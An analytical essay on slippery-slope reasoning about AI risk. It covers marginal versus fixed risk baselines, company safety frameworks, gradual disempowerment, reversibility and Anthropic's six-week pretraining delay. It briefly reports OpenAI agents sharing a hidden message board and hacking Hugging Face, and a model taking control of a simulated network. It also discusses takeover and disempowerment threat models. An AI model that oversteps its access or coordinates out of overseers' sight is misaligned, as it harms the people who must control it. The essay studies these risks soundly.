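This disagreement also affects whether she should take the first step. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, describes two views. On the possibilist view, she should compare staying at 0 with the best she could do after advancing, such as stopping at 1. On the actualist view, she should compare it with what she would in fact do, which might be to continue to 1,000. Portmore rejects both, and would count only what she could do while responding properly to her reasons. Slippery slope arguments are usually actualist, because *p*₁, the chance of the end state after the first step, depends on what people will actually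 do. That is the right way to forecast someone else's behaviour, but a developer that expects to ignore its own limit later can act now to make that less likely, so it shouldn't treat the forecast as fixed.

### Small costs that somebody rounds to zero

Another answer is to reject premise 2. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) imagine that the self-torturer tries the settings repeatedly in different orders and describes how each one feels. She describes 0 and 1,000 differently, so how often she uses a given description must change between some pair of adjacent settings. For example, she might call the pain moderate instead of slight on 3.7% of her tries at one setting and on 4% at the next. She should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

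Being poor at detecting small changes doesn't guarantee that every small change will go unnoticed. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change the reading, but if the voltage keeps rising, one of them will change it from 0 to 1.

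Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels at the moment, not about how often she would use some description. They also point out that the puzzle doesn't require imperceptible increases. If each increase in pain were barely noticeable, a large payment for it would still seem a good bargain every time.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think that this second version of the puzzle depends on a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and different in another, people tend to ignore the similar respect. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants on intelligence and experience. The first scores 2 and 6, the second 3 and 4, and the third 4 and 2. If she ignores differences of one point, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each has more experience. But the first and third differ by two points in intelligence,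 and if she cares more about intelligence, she prefers the third to the first. The self-torturer makes a similar mistake. She treats the extra pain as zero when she compares neighboring settings, and notices it only when she compares the two ends of the dial.

If pain and money can be measured on one scale, it is easy to see that some of her choices are bad. Suppose it would take $12 million to compensate her for the pain at 1,000. She would then need an average of $12,000 for each of the thousand steps, but she gets only $10,000, so at least some of them aren't worth taking.

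Tenenbaum and Raffman don't accept this reasoning. They describe a man, Barry, with chronic back pain who is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. They think he should surely accept, however bad his pain already is. But if some step on the dial isn't worth the money, someone whose pain was already at that level should refuse even a single offer. This is a problem for the arithmetic when each step adds pain, since it isn't clear that an unfelt increase is bad at all. It is much less of a problem when each step adds risk, because an extra half a percentage point makes a catastrophe more likely whether or not anyone can feel or measure it.

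### Judging the whole series

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer begins with ordinary projects such as writing a book. An author can read one more newspaper article and still finish her book, but she won't finish if she always reads one more. The project requires her to write enough overall, but not at any particular moment. It also permits her to put the newspaper down, even if she would enjoy the next article and has time for it.

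The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living a life mostly free of pain. She succeeds if she stops anywhere that serves both well enough, whether at 25 or 26. If she ends in agony, she has acted irrationally over the whole series, although no single choice was irrational.

To show that the series matters, they imagine a self-torturer with amnesia. At each setting he has forgotten the earlier offers, thinks his pain comes from an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends up in the same agony, but he doesn't seem irrational in the way the original self-torturer does, because she knew the offers formed a series.

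The answer doesn't identify the best place to stop, and Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there may be no such place. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case for revising the theory of rational choice fails if vague projects only produce further instances of the sorites paradox. Someone who has to set a limit doesn't need to settle that dispute, since any stopping point in the acceptable range will do.

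Repeated risks are a harder case. Suppose that each cigarette carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer. The risk is then about 1% for a hundred cigarettes and about 52% for a year of smoking twenty a day. Each cigarette involves the same trade-off, so under standard theory it seems rational to smoke either every one or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because a person who smokes a few and then quits seems quite rational. A defender of standard theory can answer that anyone horrified by the 52% risk has probably given too little weight to the 1 in 10,000 risk.

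### When many people each do a little

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to give a different victim a thousand turns of the dial. Now each torturer presses a button that gives all thousand victims a single turn. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any of them perceptibly worse off. Parfit concludes that we have to judge what the torturers do together, so an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that is wrong. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in the New Statesman, questions whether inflicting all thousand turns on one victim is really no worse than inflicting one turn on each of a thousand.

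Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects blaming each torturer for a thousandth of the total harm, because such shares can have nothing to do with the effects of what a person does. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each one's share is five lives. Counting shares would then justify the fifth person in joining the group, which saves nobody extra, instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die.

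Kagan looks instead at the chance that one act makes a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers could have stayed at home without changing the order. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, in which case one fewer purchase would have spared 25 chickens. On average, then, buying a chicken adds one chicken to the butcher's orders.

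He argues that the torture machine must work in a similar way. If someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he will answer "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1,000. His answer has to change somewhere, and it couldn't change if every setting felt just like the one before.

This argument is less secure than the one about chickens. The victim has to start saying "yes" at some point even if "pain" has no sharp boundary, so the answer can change without a change in feeling. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance so tiny that it is practically zero. Gunnemyr objects that a threshold in the series may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter, crossing it does no harm. By contrast, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that such cases always involve either many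 very small differences or a few large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

Elga (2023) gives a better argument in *Against the no-difference argument*, one that doesn't depend on anyone's reports of pain. It uses a lottery with a thousand equally likely tickets. Under the first set of prizes, the tickets give the victim settings 0 to 999. Under the second, each ticket gives a setting one higher, so they run from 1 to 1,000. If no setting is worse than the one before it, the second set doesn't make the victim worse off whichever ticket comes up, so it should be permissible to switch. Yet both sets offer the same chances of settings 1 to 999. Switching only replaces a chance of setting 0, which is no pain, with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which is agony, so the second set is plainly worse.

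So a torturer can't hold both that no setting is worse than the one before it and that an act is permissible whenever it is certain to leave the victim no worse off. The excuse "I make no difference" depends on both claims. Elga doesn't try to identify which setting is worse, and he sets aside cases where the chance of making a difference is very small but not zero.

An individual can still have good evidence that an act changes nothing. Kagan accepts that if you know exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, buying the 67th harms no chickens. An AI developer is in a similar position if an equally capable model without safeguards is already free to download. A developer that is only guessing what its rivals will do is more like an ordinary customer, who doesn't know how many others will buy.

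### Comparing a model with what already exists

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for judging AI by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Some studies had warned that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, could supply information useful for making biological weapons, but had not compared them with an ordinary web search. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone assessing such a danger should specify the threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence of added risk, how easily people could defend against it, and the assumptions involved. They applied this to seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most earlier work had left out some of these steps.

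The case for this comparison is strong, because withholding a model does not prevent harm that people can do as easily without it. That is the reason for subtracting *p*₀ from *p*₁. The problem arises when a developer ignores any increase below some tolerance and then measures the next increase from the new, higher level.

Suppose a developer's rule is to release a model if it raises the risk of a catastrophe by no more than one percentage point above the level its predecessor left. The developer releases ten models, each of which raises the risk by half a point.

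| Release | Points added since the previous release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tenth | 0.5 | 5.0 |

All ten models pass, and the risk rises by five points. If the developer had applied the same one-point limit to a baseline fixed before the first release, the third model would have failed. A single model that added all five points at once would have failed even under the developer's own rule. The result therefore depends on how the developer divides up its progress, which has no bearing on how dangerous the last model is. Tenenbaum and Raffman's second self-torturer ignores his earlier choices because he has amnesia, but a developer that looks only one release back doesn't have that excuse.

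This doesn't show that the ten releases were a mistake, because the example leaves out their benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would do a harm of 1,000, so that half a percentage point of risk adds an expected harm of 5. If each release brings a benefit of 4, every release does more harm than good, and together they bring a benefit of 40 and an expected harm of 50. If each brings 6, every release is worthwhile, and stopping before the third would forgo a net gain of 1 on each of the last eight. As long as the risks add up, a developer that weighed the full expected harm of each release against its benefit would also get the total right. The error is treating an expected harm of 5 as zero because it falls below the tolerance. If there is a threshold effect, later releases add more expected harm than earlier ones, and the developer would need to revise its estimate each time.

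In practice nobody can measure half a percentage point of catastrophe risk. A developer is more likely to find "no significant increase" over its last model, which may mean only that its tests can't detect one. Ten such findings in a row are compatible with a large total increase. An absolute rating, like the one Anthropic raised in August from very low to low, can at least reflect the accumulated risk.

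Regulators can make the same error. If each of ten rules adds half a percent to a company's costs, a regulator that considers only whether each new rule adds much to the current burden can approve all ten without deciding that a 5% burden is justified.

### Baselines in company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both fixed and moving baselines. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline stays the same when OpenAI releases a new model, so ten small gains all count towards the threshold.

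OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly, but it could do so again if a still less careful developer appeared. Each change could pass the test of not "meaningfully" increasing risk, even if all the changes together would fail it.

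Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 handled small steps differently. It required a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, even if several models had come out in between. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in efficiency. If each new model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the increase would be about 3.4-fold after three models and 5.1-fold after four, so the fourth would trigger the assessment. The company then had to compare the model with fixed capability thresholds. Like OpenAI, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

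A fixed baseline can mislead as well. In 2026, a comparison with the tools of 2021 leaves out what free models already let people do and the defences built since. It can correctly show that the world has become more dangerous and still be a poor guide to whether one company should withhold one model. A developer therefore needs the fixed comparison to decide whether the total risk has become unacceptable, and the moving one to decide whether withholding the model would reduce it.

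### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known example of a step that a developer treated as dangerous but that did little harm. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

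Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger and making its work harder to check. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, withholding the original could do little to stop a determined spammer.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of text from three versions out of 10. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the model. Comparing the full model only with its predecessor hid most of the change, since its gain over the May version was more than four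 times its gain over the August one. The moving baseline did no visible damage here, because even the total gain was modest.

The fears about GPT-2 itself now look exaggerated. People have since used language models for scams, spam and propaganda, but mostly models much stronger than GPT-2, and those harms would be hard to trace to its release. That doesn't make the delay unreasonable, because OpenAI could not take the parameters back once it published them, while waiting nine months only delayed other researchers' access.

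The episode made later warnings easier to dismiss, and people who think today's developers exaggerate still cite it. Although it is fair evidence that developers can overestimate the danger of their own models, it does little to show that current models are safe, because GPT-2 often lost track of a story within a page, while GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's hardest simulated network in every run.

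## Whether it is possible to stop partway

A developer can answer almost any warning about a first step by promising to stop later if things go wrong. That is a good answer unless the developer loses control along the way, which is why Walton made loss of control one of his premises.

Suppose a step has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of turning out badly, with a harm that reaches 100 unless somebody reverses the step. If nobody can reverse it, the step is worth 8 − 20 = −12 on average, so the developer should refuse to take it. If people can reverse it without further loss once the harm reaches 15, it is worth 8 − 3 = 5 on average, so the developer should try it and reverse it if it turns out badly.

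The harder case is a step that people can reverse only at a loss. If reversing it loses another 15, and people are certain to reverse it when it goes badly, the step is worth 8 − 6 = 2. If there is only a 50% chance that they will reverse it, the step is worth 8 − 13 = −5. The step is worth taking here only if that chance is above about 86%. A developer therefore needs good reason to think that it or somebody else would stop if the step went badly, and not only that they could.

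### Which steps people can take back

Publishing a model's parameters is close to irreversible. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA models to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta got some copies taken down but couldn't recall the rest. Theft has the same effect, so a developer with weak security can take an irreversible step without deciding to. Although the copies remain, the harm may fade as defenders prepare for what the model can do.

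An irreversible step doesn't always commit anyone to the next one. OpenAI couldn't recall GPT-2, but it hadn't lost control in Walton's sense, because in 2020 it could still keep the parameters of GPT-3 private and sell access to the model instead.

Dependence on AI is usually reversible, but reversing it tends to get harder over time. A benefits office that replaces its caseworkers with an AI system can easily switch back in the first month. Five years later, it would have to recruit and train new staff, and perhaps find someone who remembered how the job worked. A process like this, in which steps are easier to take than to reverse, is called a ratchet.

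There is some evidence that skills fade quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

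Changes to a model that a company runs on its own computers are much easier to undo. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began withdrawing it days later. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that it soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Withdrawing the model was technically as simple as withdrawing the update, but people had become attached to the model.

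Rules also vary in how easy they are to reverse. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty fairly easily, but repealing a licensing system won't bring back the companies it drove out of business.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful test for when delegating decisions to AI becomes dangerous. Delegation isn't a permanent loss of power as long as people keep effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The benefits office might keep the legal right to switch its system off long after losing any practical way to replace it.

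### Gradual disempowerment

An argument that people could lose control of the whole series, without any single disaster, comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six premises, which in simplified form are:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
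3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they may end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

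No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. Each could do exactly what its owner asked.

The premise that companies and governments need people has reasonable support. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and most customers can pay because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to states funded by oil, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

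The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 found no sign that resource wealth made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also have great political influence in most rich democracies, although they do little paid work. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people's labour still matters, but there has not yet been a country where almost nobody's labour matters.

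AI could remove the need for people through steps that each look sensible. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may get better prices than a rival that insists on human approval, and investors will then favour it. A student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to learn a language, so there are fewer translators to fall back on. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

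One objection is that the systems would keep each other in check. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the government could tax the companies that owned it and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state, because citizens would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on their taxes. They also point out that companies can use wealth from AI to influence policy, as the tobacco industry did for decades with its own wealth.

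This is a good argument that redistribution isn't a complete solution, but it doesn't show that the loss is irreversible. For a long time after AI had taken most jobs, people could still elect a government that taxed AI, limited its use or reserved some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gray zone but don't estimate where it ends. They leave identifying the tipping points beyond which human influence is badly compromised as a question for research.

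Their discussion of the police and army suggests where a point of no return might lie. A government today can't go too far against its own population because soldiers and officers might refuse to obey. If machines did those jobs, people who had lost their economic influence would also lose their last means of getting it back. The automation of security forces therefore probably deserves closer attention than the automation of office work.

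### Harms that build up

In gradual disempowerment, society may keep running smoothly without people in charge. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different ending, in which society breaks down. Under her accumulative hypothesis, this happens through a slow build-up of smaller harms, rather than through the decisive catastrophe usually described, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

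Her example is an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms reinforce each other. For instance, more surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. In such a society, a failure that people would once have repaired within weeks could spread from one system to the next.

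How far harms build up depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI does 5 units of damage to public trust every year, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 25 units, because a fifth of 25 is 5. If society repairs only a twentieth each year, the damage levels off at 100 units. If collapse comes at 60 units, the society with slower repair eventually collapses and the other does not, even though AI does the same damage to both each year.

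Kasirzadeh compares her hypothesis to climate change, where damage outpaces repair because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. AI harms may or may not be as slow to repair. Newspapers can expose a fake video in a day, but a hacked hospital might need months to recover. The most worrying harms damage the means of repair, as when propaganda destroys trust in newspapers. We can't tell whether harms will accumulate without knowing how quickly they can be repaired.

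In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection to both arguments: they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide, so society moves "towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organize, resist and sometimes reverse the change. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

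The criticism is fair, though a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they discuss ways to strengthen human influence. Kasirzadeh's diagram of her scenario allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička objects that neither work estimates how strong the opposition would be, but he doesn't estimate it either. Opposition also isn't always reassuring. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke severe social conflict before any such system exists.

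*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. That many signatures are evidence against the claim that society won't notice gradual gains. But the statement also says that these tools don't yet exist, and that competition puts companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

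### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree partly over whether people could recover from a failure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on a popular technology podcast. LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They differ over how fast capability will rise and whether mistakes will be recoverable, and evidence could help answer both questions.

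Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for recovery in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish inventing a new method from building products with it, and both from the much slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where errors are dangerous. As evidence, they cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

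On this view, people will have many chances to correct course. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and adapt, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They also think much future work will be supervising AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

People can make a technology safer while still depending on it, as they did with cars. Americans became so dependent on cars that they could hardly give them up, yet road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023. Proving that we can't go back to life without AI therefore doesn't prove that we can't make it safe. But making cars safer took most of a century, during which millions of people died, and no single crash could have ended the process.

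Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that adoption was already faster than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. Doctors, for example, were using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals to redesign anything. Alexander and his colleagues also expected AI to speed up its own development. This second point now seems more important, because METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. An AI company can use a new model to build the next one without waiting for cautious hospitals to buy it, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy gives little protection against a danger that arises inside the company.

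Slow change also doesn't rebut the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who never assumed that disempowerment would be quick. A hard-to-reverse shift that takes forty years leaves more time to notice a problem than one that takes four, but by the end more people will have built their lives around the new arrangement.

### What continuous progress requires

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more technical reason for confidence. For most risks, the paper recommends releasing a technology in stages, observing what goes wrong and then adding safeguards. Harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly must be prevented before they are ever observed, but precautions against dangers that don't yet exist may be useless or even counterproductive. The paper therefore recommends preparing now for dangers that foreseeable systems could pose, and waiting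 for more evidence before preparing for others.

Stopping partway is possible only if capability doesn't suddenly exceed what the safeguards can handle. The paper assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Its argument allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump.

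GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range, after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, looks like such a jump. It doesn't refute the assumption, since the range covers one kind of task and outsiders don't know how much more computing and research went into Astra. But network defenders have to deal with the change in results regardless of how much work produced it.

The assumption also does not cover calendar time, as the paper explains. If AI does more of the research, progress could be smooth relative to research effort and still look sudden to everyone else. Suppose a clear warning sign appears four doublings of METR's time horizon before the danger. Developers would have 28 months to respond at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, but only about 14 at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be ready in time at the old rate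 but about four months late at the recent one.

Google DeepMind replies that AI should speed up safety research as well. If AI cut the time needed to build the safeguard from 18 months to nine, there would be time to spare again. Google DeepMind expects tasks such as running experiments to speed up at roughly similar rates in both kinds of research, but acknowledges that the longer term is hard to predict. Its paper also leaves gradual disempowerment out of scope, so smooth progress in capability does not rebut that argument.

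Even with enough time, somebody has to notice the warning. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The problem had been visible for months, but a developer relying on gradual progress to reveal it would still have needed somebody to look.

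Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he later suggested that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). This is decent evidence that a frightening but survivable incident can change what a company does, but weaker evidence about a gradual loss of influence, which may never produce an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

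Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that slowing to 50 isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. With a second to react and good brakes, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 and 28 metres from 50, so a driver who can see 40 metres ahead can stop in time at 50 but not at 90. In Häggström's fog the driver can barely see her own hand, so slowing down only postpones the fall unless the fog lifts in the meantime. Advocates of slowing AI development are betting that safety research will lift the fog before it is too late.

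### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

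The delay is evidence against the claim that AI companies can no longer stop. Anthropic put off an important step while competing with rivals that, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is shorter than that gap, so the delay doesn't show that the company could wait for a year. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

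It also gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is probably short mainly because research continues. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, and when pretraining starts in January it can use what its researchers have learned since November.

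Anthropic's other commitment would have a larger effect if it lasted. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

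These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Even if two to three days is right, it measures only how much later the danger arrives. Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. A hundred people working on safety for those six weeks would do more than eleven person-years of work. Preventing a single theft could matter more than a few days' delay, since nobody can recall stolen parameters. The slowdown might therefore reduce the risk considerably while hardly changing when the danger arrives, but Anthropic would have to show what the extra work achieved.

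The delay is weaker evidence about whether companies act on warnings, because by Amodei's account there was no incident to act on. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. January will be a better test. If the new security and alignment standards are demanding, Anthropic should be able to say whether it has met them, and it should postpone the run again if it hasn't.

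## Whether AI rules loosen or tighten by small steps

AI companies write most of the safety rules they follow, and they revise them often. Anthropic, for example, could meet its new security and alignment standards in January by lowering them. People who worry about AI fear that each revision will weaken the rules slightly until they no longer restrain anyone, while those who worry about regulation fear that one modest law will lead to heavier ones.

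In the best-known account of how rules might move in only one direction, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919 because of the First World War, then fell to about $3 billion a year in the mid-1920s. The top income tax rate rose from 7% before the war to 77%, then fell to 25%. Higgs was more concerned with the precedents than the money. In the Depression, officials revived wartime agencies under new names, and people who had accepted such powers once accepted them more easily the second time.

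The spending figures are weaker evidence than they look, because prices had risen by more than half and about half of the federal budget in the mid-1920s went to war debts and veterans.

If rules follow a ratchet, reversals should be rarer than extensions, and each change should make the next one easier. If a company were equally likely to loosen or tighten its rules at each revision, six revisions in a row would go the same way only about 3% of the time, so such a run would suggest more than chance. But steady pressure from competitors could also produce that run, even if no revision affected the next. A critic therefore also needs to find later decisions that rely on earlier ones, for example by citing them or by using powers they created.

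### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The table sorts the main changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It omits versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly redefined terms.

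| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three; early signs of self-replication lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; a review of all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
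| 2.2, May 2025 | Its main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Some safeguards it had promised become recommendations for the whole industry | Public risk reports, outside review and a published safety roadmap |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
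| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff have to receive the full risk reports | It must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Five of these revisions loosened something and five tightened something, with no clear trend in the count, but the changes weren't equally important. Anthropic mostly loosened the rules about what it must do before training or releasing a model, and mostly tightened the rules about what it must disclose. Disclosure is valuable, since METR could only find that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration because there was a report to review. But disclosing a danger doesn't prevent a company from going ahead.

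The largest change came in version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do, and says it can't commit to the second list alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

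This is a reasonable argument about what a pause would achieve, because the chance of catastrophe might be almost as high without Anthropic's models. But the old promise was also meant to bind the company Anthropic would later become, which the argument doesn't cover. Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it had much less money at stake. Like Gandhi after his fifth pill, the later company had good reasons to move the fence, and no outsider could stop it.

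Some promises to pause remain, but they depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. This second condition fails if even one of those competitors can't make the argument. If there are four and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make it, the chance that all four can is only 41%.

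There is some evidence that earlier changes prepared the way for this one. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its policy to account for less careful rivals. Sixteen months later, rivals' behavior had become central to the whole policy. The exception may have made the rewrite easier to defend, but competition also intensified between the two changes and could have led to the same rewrite without the exception.

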